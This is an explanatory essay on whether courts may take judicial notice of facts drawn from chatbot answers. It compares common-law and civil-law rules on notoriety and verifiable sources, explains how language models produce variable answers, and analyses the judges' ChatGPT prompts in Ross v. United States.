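# When Courts May Rely on Language Model Outputs as Facts of Common Knowledge

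## What judicial notice is, and what a language model's answer is

Judicial notice is a court's acceptance of a fact as true without evidence from the parties. Courts in common-law and civil-law countries use it, mostly for facts nobody would bother to dispute. Chatbot answers are a harder case. In 2024, for example, a Dutch judge asked ChatGPT for the average lifespan of solar panels and used the answer in the judgment. Whether a court may do this depends on what judicial notice permits and on what kind of thing a chatbot's answer is.

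### Why courts excuse some facts from proof

In an ordinary lawsuit, each side alleges the facts its claim or defence needs and proves those the other side disputes, and the court decides on that material. Juries once drew on their own knowledge of a dispute, but that practice ended before the end of the eighteenth century. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Introduction* to the subject calls judicial notice "the great exception" to the modern rule that the parties supply the facts.

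Courts require proof so that the other side can challenge it. Kenneth Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, thought a trial was fair if each party could answer adverse material with rebuttal evidence, cross-examination and argument. The committee that drafted Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs judicial notice in American federal courts, quoted Davis at length and concluded that courts should drop the usual methods of proof only in clear cases. When a court does so, it tells the jury very little about it. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *2.4 Judicial Notice*, the judge simply announces a decision "to accept as proved" a fact on which nobody presented evidence.

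Courts take judicial notice mostly because requiring proof of obvious facts would be silly. Flanz (1980), in *Judicial Notice*, repeats a list of English rulings that a fortnight is too short for a human pregnancy, that people keep cats for domestic purposes, and that the streets of London are full of traffic. Nobody should have to pay a witness to swear to any of that. The American evidence scholars Thayer and Wigmore thought that saving time was the whole purpose. Their critic Edmund Morgan worried more about a party who wins a false result by disputing something no reasonable person doubts. Italian lawyers have a similar worry. De Gasperis (2024) explains in *Lo stato dell'arte su fatti notori e massime d'esperienza* that the Italian rule saves effort but also keeps a judgment from contradicting what an average person of that time and place knows.

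The disagreement between Wigmore and Morgan matters when a noticed fact turns out to be wrong. Wigmore treated notice as provisional, so the opponent could still bring evidence against the fact. Morgan thought this incoherent, because if only indisputable facts qualify, there is nothing to rebut. Under Rule 201, a civil jury must accept the noticed fact as conclusive, but a criminal jury may decline to. De Gasperis reports that under the dominant Italian view, which is close to Morgan's, a party may argue that a fact is not notorious but may not bring proof that it is false. A wrong figure from a chatbot would therefore do more harm in Morgan's system than in Wigmore's, because the test for taking notice of it is almost the losing party's only protection.

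### Two routes to notice, and two kinds of fact

A fact can qualify for judicial notice through notoriety, if people in general know it in the relevant place and time. It can also qualify through ready verifiability, if anyone can check it at once in a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question, even if few people know it. In its commentary on *Section 144* of Australia's uniform Evidence Acts, the Australian Law Reform Commission illustrates notoriety with the existence of the internet, and ready verifiability with a meteorological document that gives the time of sunrise on a particular day. Lord Sumner, in a 1923 English decision that the commission quotes in *Judicial notice at common law*, allowed judges to act on their general knowledge or on their own inquiries, provided they went to proper sources. Whether a judge may rely on a chatbot's answer depends almost entirely on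 whether the chatbot is a proper source.

Both routes concern adjudicative facts, which are facts about the parties and events of the case, such as who did what, when, and with what intent. Davis coined that term in 1942, along with "legislative fact", a general fact about the world that a court uses to interpret or develop the law. The drafters of Rule 201 illustrated legislative facts with *Hawkins v. United States* (1958). The Supreme Court there kept the rule that one spouse could not testify against the other, partly on the debatable factual ground that such testimony would be likely to destroy almost any marriage. Davis argued that judge-made law would stop growing if judges could think only about indisputable facts, and the drafters agreed. They left legislative facts outside the rule, so an American judge may look for them without meeting its test of indisputability. According to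 the chapter *Judicial Notice*, Canadian courts take notice of legislative facts more readily than of adjudicative ones, and grow stricter as a fact comes closer to deciding the case.

The line between the two kinds of fact is not always clear, and some of the numbers judges want from chatbots are hard to classify. The drafters' notes give an example from North Carolina. In 1964 the state's supreme court referred to a published table of car stopping distances while reasoning that a driver could not have stopped in time to avoid a child. A year later it disapproved of a trial judge who had admitted the same table in evidence by judicial notice. The supreme court had used the table to assess the evidence, whereas the trial judge had made it part of the evidence. The average lifespan of a solar panel is likewise a general proposition, but once a judge multiplies one claimant's yearly loss by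 it, it functions as an adjudicative fact, and the stricter test ought to apply.

### Evidence, expertise, experience and private knowledge

Judicial notice is only one way a fact can reach a decision. Fraher's *Adjudicative Facts, Non-Evidence Facts, and Permissible Jury Background Information* traces everything a jury considers to the parties' evidence and arguments, the judge, or the jurors' own background knowledge. When one party offers evidence, the other knows about it and can contest it. A party that files a chatbot transcript is at least attempting to offer evidence. When a judge questions the chatbot alone in chambers, neither party has offered the answer, and the parties may not know it exists.

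Expert opinion is the usual way to prove facts that ordinary people do not know and no reference work settles. An expert is a named person whose qualifications and method a party can question. When the Australian commission considered whether judges should take notice of "social facts", such as generalisations about human behaviour, several of those it consulted preferred expert evidence. The New South Wales Public Defenders Office warned of injustice if judges relied on material that the parties had never addressed. *Section 144* also records a federal judicial officer's view that a fact close to notorious is usually easy to prove in the normal way, which weakens any argument that courts must stretch judicial notice to save trouble.

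A rule of experience is a generalisation from ordinary life that a judge or juror uses to draw inferences from evidence. Italy's Court of Cassation distinguished it from a notorious fact in a 2023 dispute over an inventor's bill. The inventor complained that a consultancy hired to register a design had not searched for earlier patents. The lower court answered that in commercial practice such a search needs a separate agreement and fee. The Court of Cassation held that this was a rule of experience, not a notorious fact. De Gasperis describes notorious facts as individual occurrences, and rules of experience as general and applicable to future cases. In Dutch law, Article 149 of the Code of Civil Procedure exempts both from proof, and van Boom, Tuil and van der Zalm find in *Feiten van algemene bekendheid en ervaringsregels* that the categories overlap and compete.

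Common-law courts mostly do not regulate the background knowledge people use to understand evidence. When a witness to an accident mentions a "car", everyone in the courtroom assumes it had four wheels and an engine, and the drafters of Rule 201 saw no reason to regulate that assumption. Thayer had written in 1898 that all reasoning assumes something unproved. Background knowledge is what a judge already has, so a chatbot's answer about what usually happens in some trade does not qualify, though the judge who asked for it may think it does.

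A judge normally may not rely on private knowledge, meaning what the judge happens to know or finds out alone, outside the evidence. In *City of Buffalo v. Beck*, a New York court stated that neither judge nor juror may substitute personal knowledge for evidence in the name of judicial notice. According to a Zambian judgment on ZambiaLII, the English Court of Appeal decided in *Reynolds v Llanelly* that a county court judge could use general knowledge of local conditions, but went too far in relying on personal knowledge of the job prospects of a workman of a particular age and skill.

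The American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018) quotes the US model code of judicial conduct, under which a judge "shall not investigate facts in a matter independently", and a comment that extends the prohibition to electronic sources. Facts that qualify for judicial notice are an exception. The American Bar Association repeated this point in Formal Opinion 478, which the ABA Journal covered in *May judges search the internet for facts*. An American judge should therefore ask a chatbot about the facts of a pending case only if those facts qualify for judicial notice.

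Italian scholars disagree about why judges may use notorious facts despite the ban on relying on private knowledge. The Court of Cassation treats these facts as an exception to the ban. Others, De Gasperis reports, reply that a notorious fact was never private, because the community has already examined it and made it common property. A chatbot's answer fits badly into either account. It is generated from text that many people wrote, but the particular answer a judge receives may be one that nobody else has seen or checked.

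### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In training, software feeds it huge amounts of text and adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Van Duin and Rietveld (2025) explain in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* that the model picks up patterns of grammar, style and meaning this way, and writes by predicting one token after another. Developers then train it further to answer questions helpfully instead of merely continuing a text.

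If a language model gives the right figure for the lifespan of a solar panel, it does so because training made that figure probable. No one compiles a table of lifespans for it to consult. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), criticises the "mistaken assumption" that a chatbot is a lookup engine for American English. Ho was talking about the meanings of words, but his criticism also applies to facts.

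Predicting text can produce very accurate answers, though their accuracy has to be measured. But a model's confident answer does not establish that a fact is commonly known in a given town or country. The answer reflects patterns in text and the developers' tuning, neither of which measures what people there know, and many well-documented facts are known to very few people.

As a chatbot writes, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the chatbot usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "solar panels last on average" the model assigns 60 percent to "25", 25 percent to "30" and 15 percent to "20". The chance that two judges who asked the same question would get the same figure is then 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or about 45 percent, so they would get different lifespans more often than not.

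A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. Halving it from its standard value of 1 squares each probability and rescales the results, which in this example raises "25" from 60 to about 81 percent. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, though tiny differences in the servers' arithmetic can still occasionally change an answer. Ordinary chatbot users generally cannot see this setting. When one answer has nearly all the probability, reruns will agree whatever the temperature. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a model can also repeat a common error every time.

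The model changes too. Colorado Lawyer (2026) noted that ChatGPT 5.5 had replaced ChatGPT 3.5 as of June 2026. In the University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People*, Andrew Lim describes rerunning some judges' questions in April 2025. An American judge who asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping had received a qualified yes, but the newer ChatGPT-4o began by answering that it "kind of depends on the context". On the danger to a dog left in a hot car, the question in a dissent in *Ross v. United States*, ChatGPT-4o and Claude both still gave a clear warning. Lim reports no repeated runs, so the trampoline result could come from the new version or from random variation between runs. A party who checked a judge's query months later and got a different answer would have the same difficulty identifying the cause.

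The answer also depends on the prompt, the text that the user types. "How long do solar panels last?" and "Is 25 years a fair estimate for solar panels?" are requests for much the same information, but the second includes a number, which can pull the answer towards it. Van Duin and Rietveld warn that vague or ambiguous prompts can produce incoherent or wrong results. They also object that the Dutch solar-panel judgment did not give the prompt or the model version. Without those details, the parties cannot try to repeat the query, and their right to be heard (to comment on material before the court uses it against them) loses much of its value.

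Everything so far assumes that the model answers from training alone, but many chatbots can now search the web first. The software retrieves pages and adds text from them to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer with links. This helps with recent facts and gives the judge sources to check. The model can still hallucinate, which means producing fluent text that is false or that attributes to a source something the source does not contain, because it still composes the answer itself. Van Duin and Rietveld point out that it may combine pieces of information that do not belong together, or rely on a legal article that later legislation has made outdated.

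They go further and argue that a language model's output is unsuitable in principle as a basis for judicial fact-finding, even when it comes with sources, because nobody can trace how the model got from those sources to its answer. This objection is hard to answer when the output has no links, because the court can check only the answer itself. It is weaker than they think when there are links. A judge who opens the linked page, confirms that it supports the figure and cites that page no longer depends on the model's output. The judge has used the chatbot as a search engine, and the court can consider whether anyone could reasonably question the page's accuracy, as it would with an almanac or an official table. A judge who copies the figure without opening the link is still relying on the chatbot alone.

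## Facts that everyone knows

A judge who asks a chatbot a question usually does not know the answer, or at least wants to confirm it. This fits poorly with judicial notice by notoriety, which depends on people in general already knowing the fact. The problem is greater in legal systems that count only what people remember than in those that also count what people can easily find out.

### Six definitions of notoriety

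| Law | Wording | Known to whom, and where | Does it need to be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 201(b)(1) | "generally known within the trial court's territorial jurisdiction" | People in general, in the area the trial court serves | It must not be "subject to reasonable dispute" |
| Canada, *R v Find* | So notorious or generally accepted that it is not "the subject of debate among reasonable persons" | Reasonable people, in general or in a particular community | Reasonable people must not debate it |
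| Australia, Evidence Act 1995, section 144(1)(a) | "common knowledge in the locality in which the proceeding is being held or ..." | People in the locality, or people in general | It must not be "reasonably open to question" |
| Italy, Code of Civil Procedure, article 115(2) | Notions of fact that fall within common experience | A person of average culture, at a given time and place | It must be certain, not merely probable |
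| Netherlands, Code of Civil Procedure, article 149(2) | Facts or circumstances of common knowledge | The article leaves this to the courts | The article leaves this to the courts |
| Germany, Code of Civil Procedure, section 291 | Facts that are obvious (*offenkundig*) to the court | The section leaves this to the courts | The section leaves this to the courts |

The U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence* do not define "generally known". In *United States v. Jesus Bello*, Judge Lipez (1999) took a definition from a treatise, that the fact must exist "in the unaided memory of the populace". If a reasonable person would not remember the fact but would know where to find it, it can qualify only as a readily verifiable fact. Bello had hit a fellow prisoner in a detention centre in Guaynabo, Puerto Rico, and the federal charge required that the prison stand on land under United States jurisdiction.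 The trial judge thought the prison's status was both common knowledge and easy to check. The appeal court rejected the first ground because it doubted that the average person had any familiarity with the prison, but it upheld the notice because official maps and other documents settled the point. An older decision, *Weaver v. United States* (1962), is stricter, referring to facts that all reasonably intelligent people in the community know "at once with certainty", without consulting any data.

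Under the *Bello* definition, a chatbot's answer cannot make a fact notorious, because anyone who needs the answer is not relying on unaided memory. A judge might still ask a chatbot to confirm something everybody remembers, but then the public's memory justifies the judicial notice.

German and Dutch courts define common knowledge more broadly. German lawyers treat a fact as generally known if sensible people are normally aware of it or can readily confirm it in reliable sources open to everyone. (Section 291 of the German Code of Civil Procedure also covers facts a court knows from its own official work.) The Dutch Supreme Court took a similar approach in a 2011 criminal case. It included facts that the people involved in a case should know or can find without much effort in generally accessible sources, but normally excluded those that take specialist knowledge. Judges in both countries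 may therefore look up a fact and still treat it as common knowledge, so any dispute is then about the quality of the source.

Italian law is much the same. Piero Calamandrei, whose 1925 essay shaped the modern Italian definition, pointed out that farmers cannot remember every cattle fair in the neighbouring towns. De Gasperis explains that Calamandrei still considered the fairs notorious because any interested farmer could learn of them from a public notice. The fairs were part of a common stock of knowledge that any member of the community could draw on. An American court that followed *Bello* would treat the fairs as something to look up.

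A chatbot differs from Calamandrei's public notice in two ways, although it might seem to be a modern version of one. A public notice normally comes from someone with authority over the event, whereas a chatbot's answer about the fair does not come from the organisers. Every farmer who walks past the notice also reads the same words, while two people who ask a chatbot may read different answers.

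The Supreme Court of Canada set out the country's test in *R. v. Find (K.)* (2001), where it rejected an argument that charges of sexually assaulting children made jurors likely to be partial. The court called the threshold strict because judicially noticed facts are not given under oath or tested by cross-examination. In practice, according to the Canadian textbook chapter *Judicial Notice*, "everybody" means the educated, well-informed layperson, or judges as a group. For a fact that matters to a case without deciding it, an appeal court quoted on judges-juges.ca considered whether the fact would be beyond dispute for reasonable people "who have taken the trouble to inform themselves on the topic". People could use a chatbot to inform themselves, so this version of the test is more open to chatbot use than *Bello* is.

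All these courts can accept facts that only local people know. A summary of the Canadian principles in Lerners' *Of Note* includes facts accepted "either generally or within a particular community". De Gasperis reports that Italian courts have treated as notorious the resignation of a medium-sized town's mayor, a patron saint's feast day and the presence of free parking near a paid car park. They have also accepted specialist facts, such as the length of the seaside tourist season. Language models are a poor source for local facts like these, because very few people will have written about the free parking, though everyone who drives in the neighbourhood may know about it.

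None of the six systems requires a judge to verify a notorious fact independently. It is enough that no one reasonably disputes it. Italian scholars have debated whether this should be enough. Calamandrei considered a fact certain if the community agreed that it had happened. His critic De Stefano insisted that the fact must really have happened, though Paolo Comoglio, who reviewed the debate, thought De Stefano's definition ultimately depended on shared belief too. The difference would matter if a community agreed on something false.

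Courts can also be too quick to decide that everyone agrees on a fact. Several Italian trial courts have accepted as notorious that people vaccinated against Covid-19 are as contagious as people who are not, though that is a question for virologists, not for a person of average culture. Italy's Court of Cassation was more careful in 2007, when it held that average mark-ups in a line of business are not notorious, because someone has to work them out from dissimilar data. The average lifespan of a solar panel seems much closer to an average mark-up than to the date of a saint's day, because someone has to work it out too.

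### A dog in a hot car

On 20 February 2025, in *Niya Ross v. United States*, Judges Shanker, Howard and Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals had to decide whether the prosecution had proved cruelty to a dog named Cinnamon. They disagreed about how far common knowledge could support a criminal conviction, and two of them asked ChatGPT questions as part of that argument.

Niya Ross left a dog named Cinnamon in a parked car on 4 September 2023, when the temperature in Washington reached 98°F (37°C). All four windows were open three to five inches. Ross was away for about 80 minutes. A passer-by heard constant barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog after she had been in the car for about 35 to 40 minutes. An animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine", but also that a longer stay "could definitely have been fatal". Nobody measured the temperature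 inside the car. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, convicted Ross of a misdemeanour and remarked that the conclusion did not require an expert.

Strictly speaking, *Ross* is a case about sufficiency of the evidence, not judicial notice. The appeal judges had to decide whether any rational person, applying common sense to what the prosecution had proved, could have found Ross guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. The trial judge took judicial notice only of a National Weather Service printout of that day's temperatures, and the appeal did not depend on it.

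The judges voted two to one to order an acquittal. Shanker, writing for the majority, found no evidence of how hot the car was and no evidence that the dog was in distress. A 1970 precedent, *Jordan v. United States*, required proof about the particular dog on the particular occasion. The majority agreed that parked cars can get hotter than the air outside and that dogs can die in them, and called both propositions "truisms". But the prosecution had not shown that this car, which had its windows open and may have been in the shade of a tree, had become hot enough to hurt Cinnamon.

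### Why common sense has less room in a criminal trial

The prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and a generalisation from ordinary life is rarely enough to do that on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight dogs in ten would suffer after 80 minutes in a parked car on such a day. That might be enough in a civil claim, where the claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. Criminal courts do not put a percentage on reasonable doubt, but a one-in-five chance of innocence is surely too much, so the prosecution would also need evidence that Cinnamon was not one of the two dogs in ten that would be fine.

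The District of Columbia court had reasoned this way before. In *Long v. United States* (2017), the prosecution had to prove that a stolen ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. The car ran and its body was in decent condition, but the jury had no evidence of its mileage, maintenance history or purchase price. The court held that a guess could not rule out facts that might have made the car worth less than $1,000, even though most people would guess that a working car is worth more.

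Common sense can also be wrong. As an example, Shanker cited a Department of Energy web page for the claim that air under trees can be as much as 25°F cooler than air above nearby blacktop, and calculated that the inside of the car could have been 73°F. Shanker expressed no opinion on whether the page was accurate. The calculation is doubtful even if it was, because the page compares outdoor air in two places and a parked car traps heat. Deahl, in dissent, invited the majority to test the theory on the next ninety-something-degree day. The episode supports Shanker's warning more than Shanker may have intended, because a judge took a figure from a respectable official source and applied it to the wrong thing.

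Deahl thought the majority was too cautious. No witness had testified that a dog is an "animal" within the meaning of the statute, and nobody would demand proof that breaking a dog's legs with a baseball bat harms it. Prosecutors do not have to refute every innocent explanation a judge could imagine. The officer, who had answered more than fifty calls about dogs in cars, had also given actual evidence of danger.

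Deahl also held it against Ross that she had offered nothing to contradict this. In the best part of the majority opinion, Shanker replied that if a common-sense assumption stands until someone contradicts it, the defendant has to disprove it, and criminal defendants have no such burden. Lipez made a related point in *Bello*, quoting an earlier court's statement that a plea of not guilty puts everything in dispute, "even the most patent truths". That is why an American criminal jury may reject a fact that the judge has judicially noticed.

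Common sense is still sometimes enough. In *United States of America v. José Amado-Núñez*, Chief Judge Boudin (2004) upheld a conviction for transporting counterfeit tax stamps although the prosecutor had neglected to prove that the defendant's flight came from outside Puerto Rico. Witnesses had described him going through customs as an arriving passenger, and almost anyone who has flown knows that customs officers routinely check passengers from abroad but not those on domestic flights. Boudin called this "both familiar and true" and treated it as background knowledge outside Rule 201. The witnesses had supplied the particular facts, and common sense supplied a generalisation with hardly any exceptions, unlike the one about hot cars in *Ross*, which had obvious exceptions that the evidence did not exclude.

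In *R v Tsang* (2024), decided together with *R v Kruk*, the Supreme Court of Canada considered two sexual assault convictions that a lower appeal court had overturned because the trial judges had made assumptions about human behaviour without evidence. One judge had thought it unlikely that a woman would be mistaken about the feeling of penetration. The Supreme Court refused to recognise a rule against such assumptions, as York University's commentary *R v Kruk* (2024) explains, and affirmed that trial judges need common sense to assess credibility. This can be reconciled with *Ross*, because the Canadian trial judges used common sense to decide whether to believe testimony they had heard, whereas the American prosecutors wanted to use it in place of testimony that nobody had given.

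### What the judges asked ChatGPT

Deahl used a chatbot to "briefly scrutinize" his own idea of common knowledge. He first asked whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes, with the windows down a few inches, when it is 98 degrees outside. The answer began "Yes, leaving a dog in a car under these conditions is very harmful" and included a warning that the temperature inside could pass 120°F (49°C) within minutes. Three law clerks ran the same prompt and got slightly different answers, each of which began with an unequivocal yes.

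The second prompt used the facts of *Jordan*, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outdoors for about five hours at roughly 25°F (−4°C). This time the answer was that harm "depends on several factors", and one of the five listed was how long the dog stayed outside, although the prompt had specified five hours. Deahl interpreted the hot-car answer as a yes beyond a reasonable doubt and the German shepherd answer as something less. He found that both matched his common sense.

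In a footnote to the dissent, Deahl wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, because it can answer questions that most people cannot. When he asked it for the forty-first element in the periodic table, it correctly answered niobium. He claimed only that a proposition's truth is "at least a point in favor" of its being common knowledge, and that its falsity is a far stronger point against. The University of Melbourne article on the case omits this qualification and presents Deahl as having concluded from ChatGPT's confidence that the danger was common knowledge beyond reasonable doubt.

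The majority replied with its own prompt about the car in *Long*, asking what a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid with no significant dents or scratches would have been worth in 2012. ChatGPT estimated $3,000 to $5,000. Even the low end is three times the $1,000 that the prosecution in *Long* had failed to prove. If ChatGPT's confidence were a good measure of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, *Long* would have been wrongly decided.

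The majority used ChatGPT only in that footnote, to rebut the dissent, and the acquittal rests on the gaps in the trial evidence. LawNext, a legal technology news site, correctly reported that both opinions discussed using ChatGPT, but mentioned only the majority's scepticism and left out the purpose of its prompt. Such accounts have encouraged the belief that the majority used ChatGPT to support its decision. *D.C. Judge Uses ChatGPT...*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, described the exchange accurately and was tentatively "quite skeptical" that chatbot answers are reliable enough to quote in a judgment at all. Judge Howard, who joined the majority, wrote separately to approve of how both colleagues had used ChatGPT.

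Deahl then reworded the majority's question to ask whether one could say, beyond a reasonable doubt, that a working 2002 Intrepid would be worth more than $1,000 in 2012. ChatGPT answered that it "likely" would, but that certainty beyond a reasonable doubt depended on condition, mileage, location and the market. When Deahl used the same wording to ask about the dog, ChatGPT answered "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt". Deahl took this to show that ChatGPT and the court's precedents agreed after all.

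The wording of the question also mattered. When the majority asked for a price, ChatGPT gave a range well above the threshold. It hedged when Deahl asked about a legal standard, although it had no more information about the car than before. Different chatbots also apply the legal standard differently. In the reruns by Andrew Lim of the University of Melbourne, ChatGPT-4o agreed that its hot-car warning amounted to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Claude gave an equally clear warning but answered that the conclusion did not meet that standard.

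A more basic problem with Deahl's hot-car prompt is that it omitted facts that divided the court. It mentioned the open windows but not the possible shade or the officer's opinion that Cinnamon looked fine after more than half an hour. ChatGPT confirmed what every judge already accepted, that hot cars are dangerous for dogs. Its answer could not help them decide whether this car had become hot enough to harm Cinnamon.

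### From a chatbot's "yes" to common knowledge

Deahl was careful not to argue that a fact is common knowledge because ChatGPT confirms it. A busier judge might. The full argument would run like this:

1. The chatbot answers that the proposition is true.
2. So the proposition is true.
3. So many people have written that it is true.
4. So people in the relevant place know it.
5. So no reasonable person would dispute it, and the court may rely on it.

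It is often reasonable to infer that a chatbot's answer to an everyday question is true, but how reasonable depends on the subject and the wording of the prompt. For example, a judge who had tried only one of the two Intrepid prompts would have formed a different impression of how certain the car's value was.

A fact can be true even if few people have written about it. A model can learn a fact from fairly few texts, or combine other facts to produce a correct answer that appears in none of the texts it learned from. The user sees much the same confident "yes" in either case.

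A fact can also be widely published without being widely known. Niobium's place in the periodic table appears in countless chemistry books and on classroom walls, but few people could name the element from its number. In the Italian case, the neighbourhood knew about the free parking even though hardly anyone had written about it. A court that relies on notoriety therefore needs evidence that the public knows the fact, not just that it is true or has been published.

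A chatbot can correctly answer a question that many people would get wrong. For example, many people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains. Plenty of texts repeat the claim and plenty of others correct it, and a good chatbot will answer that it is false. A judge should want that answer, but it doesn't show what people believe about brains. As developers make models more accurate on obscure subjects, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence that ordinary people know the fact too. A chatbot that could answer only what the average resident of Washington can answer would be a much better guide to common knowledge, but there would be no market for it.

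Even when people know something about a subject, they may not know the fact that matters to the case. Pender Litigation's *Improper Application of Judicial Notice Leads to New Trial* describes a Canadian case in which police had found an accused man's fingerprint on a garbage bag at the scene. The trial judge took judicial notice that garbage bags come on a roll and that a person has to take off their gloves to detach one, which explained the print. Most people know that garbage bags come on a roll, but the claim about gloves was the judge's own theory, and the appeal court ordered a new trial.

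Deahl's weaker claim still holds, as a simple example shows. Suppose prosecutors have described 100 propositions as common knowledge, and 50 of them are both common knowledge and true. Of the other 50, 40 are true and 10 are false. A perfectly accurate chatbot would answer yes to the 90 true propositions, of which 50, or 56 percent, are common knowledge. A yes therefore raises the judge's confidence only from 50 to 56 percent. The chatbot would answer no to the 10 false propositions, none of which are common knowledge.

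The numbers are invented, but the lopsided result does not depend on them, because common knowledge in the legal sense has to be true, while most true propositions are not common knowledge. A judge can therefore sensibly use a chatbot to test an assumption and reconsider it if the chatbot answers no. Chatbots make mistakes, so a no is only a reason to check. If the chatbot answers yes, the judge has little more reason than before to treat the assumption as common knowledge.

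### The model as a record of what people write

A better argument for using a language model is that it is a record of what circulates widely, rather than an authority on truth. Friedrich Stein, who published one of the first systematic studies of notorious facts in Germany in 1893, similarly defined them as facts whose dissemination nobody could contest. De Gasperis explains that in Italian law a fact can become notorious through the press, broadcasting and the web, even if the public has not observed it directly.

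If common knowledge depends on how widely a fact circulates, a system trained on an enormous amount of public text can help a judge, who generalises from one person's experience. Deahl acknowledged in a footnote that someone born and raised in Arizona has had more frequent and more painful encounters with hot cars than most people. A model's training text also includes writing by people from cold places and by people who have never owned a car or a dog.

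The argument is most convincing for facts like the danger of hot cars. Animal charities and public agencies repeat the warning every summer, newspapers report the deaths, and almost everyone who drives has felt the heat inside a parked car. The danger is real, widely published and widely known. But a judge can tell that it is widely known only by considering the warnings and drivers' experience, because ChatGPT would have answered correctly even if hardly anyone in Washington had known.

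A court can't tell from a model's yes how many texts contain the statement, or who wrote and read them. What people write is also a skewed sample of what they know, because they seldom write down what everybody takes for granted. Safety advice is skewed in another way, since a charity that wants owners never to leave a dog in a hot car has no reason to dwell on shade and open windows. That may be why ChatGPT's answer to Deahl ended with advice never to do it, "even with the windows cracked", although the court had to decide, among other things, what effect the open windows had.

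A chatbot's plain yes also doesn't distinguish between what people know in Washington and what they know in Melbourne, although the American and Australian tests both start from the place where the court sits. A judge could improve the prompt by asking what share of adults in Washington know that a dog is in danger in a hot car, which is at least a question about knowledge. But nobody could audit the chatbot's estimate unless it had found a survey, and then it would be better to cite the survey itself. Similarly, local newspaper reports and official warnings are better evidence than a chatbot's yes that a message reached the public. They have dates and readers, so a party who doubts that people in the district saw them has something definite to dispute.

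## Facts that can be looked up in a source nobody can reasonably question

A court can also take judicial notice of a fact that few people know, if anyone can check it at once in a source nobody can reasonably question. For example, few people remember that 4 September 2023, the day Niya Ross left Cinnamon in a hot car, was a Monday, but any calendar for that year confirms it. This route looks more promising for a judge with a chatbot, because neither the judge nor the public has to know the answer beforehand, provided the source is good enough.

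### What makes a source good enough

*Article II. Judicial Notice (Rule 201)* gives the current wording of Rule 201(b)(2), which covers a fact that "can be accurately and readily determined from sources whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". The Supreme Court of Canada's test in *Find* refers to "readily accessible sources of indisputable accuracy". Section 144 of the Australian Acts is a little narrower because it requires a document "the authority of which cannot reasonably be questioned".

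Calendars, official weather records and distances on a map are the easy cases. Notter (2025), in *Why Trial Lawyers Should Take Greater Notice of Rule 201*, adds census data, court records, boundaries, trademark registrations and product labels. An American judge may take notice of such facts without being asked, and must do so if a party asks and supplies the necessary information, such as the official weather record.

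The test applies to the source as well as the answer. A judge who hears the correct rainfall figure from a stranger on a train still lacks a proper source for it. Likewise, a chatbot's answer does not qualify merely because it is correct.

A source can also be beyond question for one fact and useless for another. The National Weather Service printout in *Ross* established how hot it was outdoors in Washington, but not how hot it was inside the car. Similarly, a map can establish the straight-line distance between two addresses, but not how long the drive took on a particular Friday afternoon, which depends on the traffic.

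### Google Maps, company websites and Wikipedia in American courts

American judges applied this test to online sources well before chatbots became common. In *United States v. Perea-Rey* (2012), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit took judicial notice of a Google map and satellite image, but only to establish the general location of a house.

The same court went further in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). A man accused of re-entering the country illegally testified that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors answered with a Google Earth image on which a tack marked the coordinates an agent had recorded. If a person had placed the tack by hand, it might have counted as an out-of-court statement, which the hearsay rule generally excludes. The appeal judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth, got an identical tack, and took judicial notice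 that the program had placed the prosecutors' tack automatically.

The tack that mapping software places at a set of coordinates is about as close as the older cases come to judicial notice of a computer's output. Anyone who enters the same coordinates gets the same tack, but people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers.

Courts have reached different conclusions about company websites. In *O'Toole v. Northrop Grumman* (2007), the Tenth Circuit held that a trial judge should have taken notice of the past returns of a company's retirement funds, which the company had published on its own website and gave no reason to doubt. In *Victaulic v. Tieman* (2007), the Third Circuit criticised a trial judge for using a company's website to find out what business it was in, noting that such sites are marketing tools and that marketing is full of exaggeration. Both companies were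 describing themselves, but fund returns are a record of past figures, whereas a company's description of its business is partly advertising.

Courts have been more skeptical of Wikipedia. In *Badasa v. Mukasey* (2008), the Eighth Circuit sent back an asylum case in which an immigration judge had relied partly on a Wikipedia article about the applicant's travel document. The court quoted Wikipedia's own warnings that an article may be in the middle of a large edit or may recently have been vandalized.

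Van Duin and Rietveld point out that OpenAI, in its terms of use, tells people not to treat ChatGPT's output as a sole source of truth. This counts against treating ChatGPT as an unquestionable source, though not decisively. Google also warns users of its maps that actual conditions may differ, but courts still use the maps for distances and locations, which anyone can check against another map.

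### Codes that do not mention looking things up

The Italian, German and Dutch codes of civil procedure exempt obvious or commonly known facts from proof, but they have no equivalent of Rule 201(b)(2). Judges in those countries still look things up, so their courts have had to fit what they find into a category meant for common knowledge.

The Dutch courts' broad definition of common knowledge already covers facts that are easy to look up. But Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026), both lawyers at a Dutch district court, note in *AI en rechtspraak* that under the case law a fact does not become common knowledge merely because a public source contains it. They think this applies even more strongly to chatbots, which can put almost any specialist subject into plain language. A judge who understands the answer easily may forget that it was a specialist question.

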